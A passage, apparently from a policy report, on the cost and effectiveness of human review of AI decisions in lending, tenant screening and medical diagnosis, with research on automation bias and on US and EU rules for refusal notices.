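Time is the easiest of the four to calculate. Suppose a lender receives 6,000 loan applications a month and its tool recommends refusing 30% of them, or 1,800. A reviewer needs 20 minutes to check a file and confirm the refusal, but 50 minutes to override it, because that requires a written justification. If reviewers override one recommendation in ten, each review takes 23 minutes on average, and all 1,800 take 690 hours a month.

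A full-time reviewer might have 120 hours a month for files after leave, training and meetings. The lender therefore needs six reviewers, who together have only 30 spare hours a month. If one is away for the month, about 235 files will go unread or get a hurried check.

If a tenth of the 1,620 people whose refusals stand appeal, and each appeal takes 40 minutes, the lender needs another 108 hours from people who did not make the original decisions, which requires a seventh reviewer. If the tool runs on Claude, a qualified person must also check the 4,200 recommended approvals, because Anthropic's exemption for favourable decisions does not include loans. At five minutes each, those checks take 350 hours and require three more reviewers. At $60 an hour for 150 paid hours a month each, the ten reviewers cost $90,000 a month, or $15 per application.

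If a lender has two reviewers, they have eight minutes for each recommended refusal, even if they ignore appeals and approvals. Since an override takes 50 minutes, they can keep up only by agreeing with the tool nearly every time. Even in a fully staffed team, a reviewer who overrides one case in ten closes about 313 files a month, compared with 360 for one who always agrees. A manager who judges staff by files closed will conclude that the more careful reviewer is 13% less productive.

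## Does human review catch the machine's mistakes?

Even a fully staffed review team catches only some of a system's mistakes, and it also overturns some correct decisions. In most experiments, people who see an AI's advice do better than people working alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

### Counting both kinds of error

Suppose a lender's tool refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer overturns 40 of the wrongful refusals but also 45 (5%) of the 900 correct ones. Wrongful refusals fall from 100 to 60, but the 45 wrongful approvals raise total errors from 100 to 105.

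The reviewer showed real skill, correcting 40 mistakes by overturning 85 refusals, when overturning 85 at random would have corrected only eight or nine. The total number of mistakes still rose, because the other 45 refusals had been correct. There were nine correct refusals for every wrong one, so overturning even a small share of the correct ones added many mistakes.

Leaving aside the reviewer's pay, the review does more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.125 times (45 divided by 40) as bad as a wrongful approval. The table shows how this break-even point changes when the tool is better or worse and the reviewer's habits stay the same.

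| Wrong refusals in 1,000 | Caught (40%) | Correct refusals overturned (5%) | Total errors after review | Review pays if a wrongful refusal is worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120 | 35 | 215 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 | 6.1 |

A lender that counts only its own money may well decide against review. If a repaid loan earns it $600 and a default loses $4,000, the 40 rescued borrowers bring in $24,000 and the 45 bad loans cost $180,000. This calculation leaves out the harm to good borrowers who are refused and to borrowers who default. The executive who approves the tool should therefore record how serious each error is relative to the other, because otherwise the lending team will decide based on its profit target.

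### Early experiments

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether borrowers would default, and showed some of them a risk score in one of several formats. Some formats improved the predictions. Whatever the format, participants could not tell how accurate their own predictions or the score had been, and they did not rely on the score more when it was more accurate.

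Green and Chen's later experiment (2021) had 2,140 participants, some of whom decided on simulated government loans for home improvements. Seeing the risk score made these participants' predictions more accurate, but it also made the participants more cautious, which reduced the aid they awarded by 8.3%. A score can evidently change how much weight reviewers give to risk as well as how they estimate it.

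Those participants were not professionals, but Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 American hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. On their own they were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without an explanation and by 4.4 points with one.

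The researchers also built deliberately biased models, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The explanations, heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used, should have exposed the fault. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when explanations were shown, and the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

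### Hundreds of experiments together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The second figure averages two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. With bird photographs, an AI of the same accuracy helped people improve from 81% to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. These results weaken the case for using human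 review mainly as a check on tools that outperform staff.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) updated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI scored 0.53 above people alone. In the 171 results that also tested the AI by itself, the combination scored 0.35 below the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong. But the pattern closely matches the earlier one.

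Neither average is enough to decide whether to require human review. An organisation that is not allowed to let AI decide alone can only compare its staff with and without the tool, and AI usually helps them. In both averages, wrongful refusals count the same as other errors. Results also vary so much between experiments that a lender cannot predict its own from a pooled average.

### Trials with language models

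A 2024 trial gave 50 physicians up to six written cases each and let half of them use a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, but physicians with access to it gained little of that advantage.

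Other physicians changed their decisions after seeing AI advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, asked for their decisions, and then let them reconsider with advice from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. No group reconsidered without advice, so part of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

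Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how errors in a language model's advice affected 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI. Half received sound recommendations from the model on six cases. The others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. Average scores were about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, although every physician was free to ignore the model.

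Experiments on lending still rely heavily on volunteers. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy from eleven facts, such as income and credit history, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answers. Some could also ask the system about its reasoning in a chat. These participants felt they understood the system better and trusted it more, but they still followed it too often when it was wrong. This problem was worse when a language model ran the chat. Letting underwriters question an AI in this way is therefore a doubtful safeguard against its mistakes.

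Evidence from a live clinic is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' notes on patients who had first talked to a chatbot with notes on patients who had not. If the specialists had been copying the chatbot's assessments, the two sets should have looked different, and they did not. This shows that doctors in ordinary practice don't necessarily adopt the software's assessments, though it does not show that they caught its errors.

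The models in most of these trials are much less capable than those on sale today. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but reviewers will not necessarily catch a larger share of those that remain.

### Why reviewers miss errors, and why they reject good advice

Automation bias explains much of why human reviewers miss the machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

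| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Few products on the market would be wrong in 30% of cases, so the figures don't apply directly to clinics. But even the most experienced group lost nearly half its accuracy.

Reviewers can also go wrong by doing nothing. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows bad advice despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. A leasing agent who never asks whether an eviction case was dismissed, because the summary did not mention a dismissal, has made an error of omission that a check of the agent's overrides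 would not reveal.

The opposite tendency is to reject good advice. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) called it "algorithm aversion". People became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a person. Apparently, they forgave a person's mistakes more readily. An underwriter who remembers one absurd refusal by an algorithm may distrust many later ones that are sound.

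Time pressure seems to make human review less accurate. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. Bad advice led them to abandon a correct first estimate about 7% of the time. A time limit did not make this more common, but it seemed to push their estimates further off. The experts had looked at each image before they saw the advice, which an underwriter with 200 refusals a day may not do.

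Rare errors are harder to find. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the same effect occurs with loan files, the reviewer in the last row of the earlier table would catch fewer than 40% of the mistakes, and the case for checking every refusal would weaken further.

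Finally, reviewers often don't know where the model is weak. A tool may do well on salaried applicants and badly on people with seasonal work, but show the same high confidence for both. Of 22 health professionals interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 worried about mistakes that the AI presents with high certainty. One surgeon pointed out that people can tell when junior doctors are unsure.

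Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help reviewers catch the machine's mistakes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and highlighting the parts of the scan behind each prediction raised it only to 88.5%. Written reasoning may help more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. A radiologist can check each written step against the scan, whereas highlighting shows which parts of the scan influenced the prediction but not how. But the written steps may not be the model's true reasons.

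### The case against requiring review

If the AI is much better than the reviewer, a rule that lets the reviewer overrule it may harm the people it is meant to protect. The best evidence for this is a Microsoft study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians with textbooks and online references correctly diagnosed 36%, and those without them 22%. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

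The test was more realistic than a multiple-choice exam. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the method. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what a doctor would learn from each request. Another grades the final diagnosis.

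In 100 of the hard cases, the system gets 83 right and 17 wrong. A reviewing physician who corrected 36% of the wrong diagnoses would help about six patients, so review would do net harm if the physician also changed seven of the 83 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. A physician who would have missed most of those 83 without the system could easily do that. Review also takes time that the physician could spend seeing other patients.

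However, the study did not test review. It compared the system with physicians working separately, and judging whether a proposed diagnosis fits the facts is easier than thinking of it. The hard cases included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find a disease in someone who had none. The physicians in that earlier version were all generalists, who in practice would refer such patients to a specialist.

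Simulated cases also don't require anyone to examine a frightened patient, notice that the story has changed since yesterday, or decide whether an elderly person can tolerate another biopsy. If a test did not appear in the published case, the second model made up a plausible result. The simulation also doesn't show whether the patient got better. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports that the researchers will next test the system's ability to triage patients in the waiting room of a Boston emergency department, which should resolve some of these doubts.

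Diagnosis also differs from the other decisions in this report in how well its answers can be checked. Doctors eventually confirmed the answers to the hard cases published in medical journals. Lenders seldom have comparable proof, because they have no repayment record for the people they refuse. The argument for dropping human review of a particular decision depends on such proof, which is currently strongest for diagnosis and weak for tenant screening.

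### Does a human in the loop make bad systems respectable?

In a 2022 article, Green uses the same evidence to argue that people mostly cannot catch an algorithm's errors and that agencies should have to prove their oversight works. After examining 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, he also objects that such policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that could not defend a flawed tool on its merits can still adopt it by promising that a person will make the final decision, and critics who have won that promise may stop asking whether the agency should use the tool at all.

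Under his proposal, the agency would also have to justify using an algorithm at all for that decision, and the public could review the plan and reject it.

Experienced staff sometimes catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had information about the family from the call and from county records.

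Another reply is that Green holds AI to a higher standard than the process it replaces. Few lenders could prove that their underwriters' judgement works, and requiring proof only for new tools favours existing methods. This complaint is fair if the requirement blocks a tool for years, but not if the requirement can be met with a few hundred test cases, which an organisation could also use to measure its existing staff.

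Green seems right to criticize rules that treat a reviewer's presence as a sufficient safeguard, but his evidence is less relevant to appeals. In many experiments the reviewer has little information that the AI lacks, while a person who appeals often provides something new, such as the court record in Mikhail Arroyo's case. A reviewer may be able to understand a dismissal order even if they are poor at judging whether a score is wrong.

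### Review designs that researchers have tested

**Judging before seeing the output.** Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) found in an experiment with 199 people that designs which made them think before they got the AI's answer reduced their reliance on bad advice more than explanations did. Participants liked those designs least. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. So this method reduces automation bias partly by making people more reluctant to change their minds. It is still useful because comparing the first judgment with the final one shows whether the tool changed the decision.

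AI can also check a person's decisions. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Clinicians worked as usual, and a tool built on an OpenAI model interrupted only when it detected a possible mistake. Expert reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The study, in which OpenAI took part, did not establish that patients recovered better. A lender could copy the arrangement by letting underwriters decide first and having the tool flag only refusals that look mistaken.

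Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested the idea of sending only uncertain cases to people, using data from an experiment with 180 radiologists, who gave too little weight to the AI's predictions. They concluded that, unless radiologists learned to use the predictions better, most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI. A Swedish mammography trial has since used AI to decide how many radiologists read each scan (see the section on diagnosis and treatment).

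In the lender's case, suppose the 300 refusals the tool is least confident about contain 70 of the 100 mistakes. Reviewers who check only those 300, with the same skill as before, catch 28 mistakes and overturn about 12 correct refusals. Total errors fall from 105 under full review to 84, but the number of people still wrongly refused rises from 60 to 72. However, reviewers now have more than three times as long for each file. If the extra time raises their catch rate to 60%, wrongful refusals fall to 58 and total errors to 70, both lower than under full review.

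All this depends on the tool being less confident when it is wrong. Thirty of the mistakes are in the 700 files that nobody opens, and those mistakes probably include the odd cases that the tool misunderstands completely. The lender should have staff read a random sample of those files too. Anthropic and OpenAI require human review, so their customers can't leave refusals unread but could still spend more time on the uncertain files.

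**Planting known errors.** Airport security services insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert and measure how many they find. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) tried something similar when training people on a simulated process-control plant. Participants who had experienced failures of the automated aid checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but some still followed a wrong diagnosis. Planted errors are probably more useful for measuring how often reviewers miss mistakes than for stopping them from missing any.

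The lender could add 50 invented files with known mistakes to a month's 1,800 recommended refusals. Reviewing them at 23 minutes each would take about 19 hours. If the team caught 20 of them, its true catch rate would probably lie between 26% and 54%. That estimate is imprecise, but far better than having none, which is the usual position. The invented files must not contain a real applicant's details, and their errors should resemble those the tool actually makes, such as adding another person's debts to an applicant's file.

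**Auditing overrides.** Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) compared American judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's recommendations. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed it. A single override rule for all reviewers would therefore either allow most reviewers' mistakes or block the skilled minority's better decisions.

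Overrides of loan refusals are unusually easy to audit, because the applicant gets the loan and either repays it or doesn't. The lender in the first example would eventually learn that 40 of its 85 overrides were right. But with six reviewers, that is only about 14 overrides each, too few to rank them, so the lender would need to collect results for a year or more. Auditing overrides also misses the 60 wrongful refusals that reviewers upheld, and it can't assess a reviewer who never overrides anything. The lender can test whether reviewers catch wrongful refusals by planting errors among their cases.

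None of these trials shows what happens after six months in the job. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) classifies experiments by whether they use real workplaces or contrived cases, whether they measure how the effect changes as people see more of the algorithm's output, and whether they randomise decision-makers or single decisions. This last choice matters when a lender compares two review designs. If the same underwriter judges one file before seeing the output and the next file after, habits from one method will carry over to the other. Assigning each underwriter to a single method avoids this, but with three people per method, one unusually careful reviewer could determine the result.

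## What must people be told when a decision goes against them?

American lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons. Landlords and insurers mostly have a lighter federal duty, which is to disclose when an outside company's report on a person counted against them and to name the company. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require many organisations to explain what part automated technology played. People in the EU can ask for an explanation of some decisions.

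Appeals depend on these notices, because applicants can't supply new evidence unless they know what went wrong.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains its detailed rules. Lenders must give notice of adverse action even when they have treated everyone fairly. In credit, adverse action includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and refusing to raise a credit limit.

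A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must also give notice within 30 days of refusing an incomplete application or acting against an existing account. If two people apply together, the lender need only notify the primary applicant, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Adverse Action Notices and Disclosures*, a guide for lenders.

The lender can give its reasons in the notice or just tell applicants that they may ask for them. In the second case, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011), the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer. Because the lender also has 30 days to send the notice, someone who completes an application on 1 March might not learn the reasons until 29 June. Few people can put off buying a car for that long, so a lender that cares about errors should give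 its reasons in the notice.

Regulation B also doesn't require lenders to give reasons to applicants who accept a worse offer than they asked for. If an applicant asks for $10,000 and accepts an offer of $6,000, the lender has not taken adverse action under the regulation. If the applicant turns the offer down, the lender must send a notice within 90 days of making it.

The regulation rules out two common explanations: that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards, and that they "failed to achieve a qualifying score". Both just restate the refusal. An applicant told only that they scored 58 and needed 65 cannot tell whether the lender mistakenly counted someone else's debt as theirs.

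Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, lenders must disclose the factors they actually scored and may not omit a principal factor because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must say so in the letter. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

The reasons can still leave out how a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived there too briefly. Most people could guess that, but an applicant who is told "age of automobile" might reasonably wonder whether the lender wanted an older car or a newer one.

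### A defective letter and a sound one

Suppose a model scores a $9,000 loan application at 58, and the minimum is 65. The factors that lowered the score most were two missed card payments, only eight months in the current job and high debts relative to income. The lender also used a credit report.

| Part of the letter | Defective | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "We cannot offer you credit at this time." | "We have refused your application of 1 March for a $9,000 personal loan." |
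| Reasons | "Your application did not reach the minimum score on our automated system." | "Late payments on credit accounts; length of employment; debts too high for your income." |
| Credit report | "We used information from a credit report." | The credit bureau's name and contact details, the credit score used and the main factors behind it, and the rights to a free copy and to dispute errors |
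| Discrimination notice | None | The standard paragraph on the ECOA, with the name of the agency that supervises the lender |

Adding the credit bureau's factors to the defective letter would not fix it, because those factors may differ from the lender's reasons. For example, the bureau might list "too many recent inquiries" as a factor in its score, while the lender's model ignored inquiries and counted the applicant's short time in the job against them. The CFPB therefore treats the bureau's factors and the lender's reasons as separate disclosures.

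When a model and an underwriter both assess an application, the reasons for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the model passes the application and the underwriter then refuses it, the letter must give the underwriter's reasons. If the model returns a borderline score and the underwriter refuses after a full assessment, the letter must give reasons from both. A lender therefore must record both the model's output and what its underwriters relied on.

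A lender that uses a language model to draft refusal letters also risks giving applicants the wrong reason. A model that doesn't have the actual factors may well write "insufficient income", because that is a plausible reason for refusing almost any loan. The lender should give the model a fixed list of reasons and check that the letter contains those and no others. The next section discusses whether anyone can reliably extract that list from a complex scoring model.

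A refusal letter can comply with the ECOA and Regulation B without mentioning AI, beyond what the stated reasons reveal. Both deal with why the lender refused, whatever method it used to decide.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB twice explained how these rules apply to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. The bureau also warned that methods which explain a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check those approximations.

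The second circular dealt with the checklists of reasons in the sample notices in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. In September 2023 the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on the list if it was not the true one. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation. If a customer's credit limit fell because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would usually be too vague.

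The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* page records. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew together. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), a consumer advocacy group, points out that the bureau objected to guidance in general as a burden on industry and did not criticise the content of any of the documents.

The duty to give reasons remains because Congress put it in the ECOA, not the circulars. Regulation B and its official commentary still contain the rules on qualifying scores, actual factors and the age of the automobile. The bureau could withdraw the circulars by publishing a notice, but changing the regulation takes a formal rulemaking. Courts were never bound by the circulars and can still find their reasoning persuasive.

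The CFPB does not expressly tell lenders in any current guidance to avoid a model they can't explain, so a lender could now argue that a rough approximation of its model's reasons is good enough. That would be risky, because if the approximation yields the wrong factor, the letter breaches the same sentence of the commentary as before.

The bigger change is in enforcement. The bureau said in 2025 that it was reducing enforcement and leaving more of it to others, and that it would not prioritise action against companies for departing from withdrawn guidance. There seems to have been no prominent federal case in 2026 over reasons produced by an AI lending model. States have been more active. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's allegations about its lending, including that its refusal notices were inadequate.

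Applicants can also sue under the ECOA. They have five years to do so, and can recover their losses, legal costs and up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case. A letter sent this month could therefore come before a court in 2031, when the CFPB may have different leaders, so lenders would be unwise to design their notices around the current lull in enforcement.

### When a report leads to the refusal

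The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies to more kinds of decision than the ECOA but requires less explanation. It covers consumer reports, such as credit reports and tenant-screening reports, which companies compile about people for others to use in decisions on credit, insurance, housing or jobs. If a landlord, insurer or lender takes adverse action based even partly on such a report, it must notify the person.

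The FCRA notice must name the company that supplied the report and give its contact details. It must also say that the company did not make the decision, that the person can get a free copy of the report within 60 days, and that they can dispute errors. If the decision-maker used a credit score, the notice must include the score and the main factors that lowered it. The act sets no deadline, though Wolters Kluwer advises lenders to send the notice within a reasonable time. Unlike Regulation B, the act requires notice to every applicant on a joint application.

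A landlord can meet all these requirements without giving a reason. "We refused your application partly because of a report from this company" is enough under federal law. The renter has to get the report and work out which entry led to the refusal, and the report may contain several that could explain it.

For insurance, adverse action includes charging more because of the report. A new customer has no earlier premium to compare, so in *Safeco Insurance Co. v. Burr* (2007) the US Supreme Court compared the premium with what the insurer would have charged without taking the customer's credit into account. If that neutral premium is $1,000, the insurer must notify a customer who pays $1,150 because of a poor credit score, but not one who pays $950, even if someone with excellent credit would pay $800. Many states also require insurers that use credit information to give the main reasons for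 an adverse action. Refusals of health coverage follow separate rules, which a later section covers.

Lenders have a similar duty when they approve a loan on materially worse terms because of a credit report. They must either send a "risk-based pricing" notice or give applicants their credit scores with some context. People who accept a worse offer therefore get some information, but not the lender's own reasons.

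Most courts have held that people cannot sue a company for failing to send an FCRA adverse action notice, because Congress left enforcement of that section to regulators. People can sue the company that produced the report over inaccuracies and badly handled disputes. But a renter who never receives the notice may not know there is a report to dispute.

### Two renters, one report

Suppose a renter named Laura Bennett applies for an apartment on 3 March. The screening company searches court records for her name and finds an eviction judgment against another Laura Bennett, who has a different date of birth. It adds the judgment to the applicant's report, its model lowers her score, and the landlord rejects her application the next day.

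The landlord's notice names the screening company. The applicant gets the report, sees an address where she has never lived, and sends a dispute on 7 March with her old lease and proof of her date of birth. The company must investigate free of charge. It has 30 days, until 6 April, and up to 15 more if she sends further relevant information during that time. It must pass the dispute to whoever supplied the record within five business days of receiving it. It must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify, and send her the results within five business days of finishing the investigation.

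She can ask the company to send the correction to anyone who received the report for a housing decision in the past six months. If the company upholds the entry, she can add a short statement to her file. She can sue for her losses if the company's procedures were unreasonable. If the violation was wilful, she can claim $100 to $1,000 without proving any loss, and possibly punitive damages.

None of this requires the landlord to wait. If he lets the apartment to someone else on 12 March, she will not get it even if she wins the dispute. The dispute mainly protects her next application, so she should also send the same documents to the landlord on the day she finds the mistake.

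In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a TransUnion report had wrongly matched his name to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The software compared only first and last names. A class of 8,185 people sued, but the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business could claim damages in federal court over the inaccurate alerts. The others had the same false alert in their files, but no business had seen it.

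The CFPB advised in 2021 that matching on names alone breaches the FCRA. The bureau withdrew this advice in May 2025, along with guidance on background screening and on how to investigate disputes. As with the credit circulars, the withdrawal did not change the duties in the act. A date of birth would have distinguished the two Laura Bennetts, and a screening company that had one and ignored it would struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable.

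### Where the federal duty stops

If the landlord finds the eviction judgment himself on the court's free website, or telephones her previous landlord and gets a bad reference, no reporting company is involved. He therefore owes her no FCRA notice, and there is no company to investigate a dispute.

A score that a landlord buys from a screening company is part of a consumer report, but his own analysis of documents from the applicant generally is not. This is probably still the case if he uploads her pay stubs to a chatbot and follows its advice to refuse her. The renter may therefore learn less when a landlord uses a general chatbot than when he buys a specialist product, although the chatbot's advice may be worse.

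In *Laramore v. Ritchie Realty* (2005), a federal appeals court held that an ordinary residential lease is not a credit transaction, so the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not require landlords to give reasons for rejecting an applicant. Public housing authorities must tell applicants why they are ineligible and offer an informal hearing, but most private renters depend on state law for any right to an explanation.

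If a lender refuses someone based on its own model, using only the application form and its own records, it does not have to send an FCRA notice, but it must still give its reasons in an ECOA notice.

### Colorado: before and after the decision

Colorado's act covers much of what federal law leaves out because it applies whether or not the deployer bought a report. The material-influence test and exemptions described earlier still limit what it covers.

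The notice before use, which can be a public posting, must tell people that the deployer uses the technology in decisions about them and how to get more information. California requires more detail. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business there must explain in advance which categories of data affect the output, what role a human plays, and how it would decide the case of someone who opts out.

Along with the plain-language description due within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a deployer in Colorado must explain the person's rights. It must also give them a simple way to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data the tool used. The law does not expressly require the deployer to give its reasons. A landlord could apparently comply with the text by writing that an automated score contributed to the refusal, without explaining the score.

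The Colorado Department of Law proposed to close that gap in its August draft rules. The disclosure would have to state the principal reasons for the decision, and citing "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. If the decision rested on a score, the deployer would have to disclose the score and identify the data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, a renter must pay a deposit of two months' rent instead of one. The letter would have to disclose the renter's risk score of 82 out of 100 for future property damage and trace it to their rental history and credit score. A deployer that could not explain how the tool influenced the decision would be in breach.

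The draft is looser than Regulation B in one respect. It accepts "credit score and length of employment" as specific reasons. A credit score summarizes other facts, so a renter given that reason still has to find out what lowered the score.

People can ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate personal data, but this right doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. Laura Bennett could have the false eviction removed, but could not demand a different score. The act also doesn't expressly require the landlord to run the tool again after a correction, so she should ask for human review when she requests the correction.

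### Can one letter do both jobs?

A creditor need not send a second letter if its federal notice also satisfies Colorado's requirements. An ordinary ECOA notice will not do so by itself, because it omits the technology and the rights to correction and review. A Colorado lender could add a paragraph like this one:

"We used an automated score in this decision, and a loan officer reviewed it. On this page, you can find out what software and data we used, correct the data, or ask a person to reconsider."

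Regulation B allows 30 days from the date a new application is complete, while Colorado allows 30 days from the decision, so a combined letter that meets the federal deadline will usually meet the state one too. For counteroffers, however, federal law allows 90 days after an offer that the applicant does not accept, while Colorado would allow only 30 if the smaller offer counts as an adverse outcome.

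The August draft extends the same arrangement to FCRA notices, which helps landlords. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, welcomed the draft's standards for when a federal notice is enough. Some decisions will still need a separate Colorado notice. Sending an overdue card account to collections, for example, generally requires no ECOA notice, but the draft treats it as an adverse outcome if automated technology materially influenced the decision.

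Colorado's attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banks and technology companies raised possible conflicts with existing laws at the October hearing. A deployer can safely start on the parts that are in the act itself, but should check the final rules before printing its letters.

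Two disputes over the October draft affect what people would learn. The draft requires deployers to name their data sources, including those a vendor used on their behalf. Crenshaw calls this unworkable for companies with many suppliers and proposes categories such as "public records". Categories would be easier for companies but much less useful to someone like Laura Bennett, who needs to know which court or data broker has the false record. If the deployer doesn't control the data, the draft gives it 15 days to list everyone who holds the data. Crenshaw wants deployers to have 45 days and to list only the direct supplier. The extra time seems reasonable for a small landlord.

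He also objects to disclosing scores, because competitors or fraudsters might use them to reconstruct the model. One applicant's score reveals very little about the model. Someone who submitted thousands of slightly different applications could learn a good deal, but a lender can detect and limit that without hiding scores from other applicants.

Attorney general Phil Weiser leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide how leniently to enforce the Colorado act at first. Companies may argue that the FCRA overrides part of the act, because the FCRA bars states from regulating some duties of companies that take adverse action based on consumer reports. Courts have not settled this, because the act is not yet in force.

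### An explanation on request in Europe

Under the EU's GDPR, an organisation must tell people in advance if it will make a solely automated decision with significant effects, and anyone affected can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation normally has one month to answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what this answer must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025.

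A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. An Austrian court found the firm's answer inadequate, and a dispute over enforcing that ruling reached the EU court.

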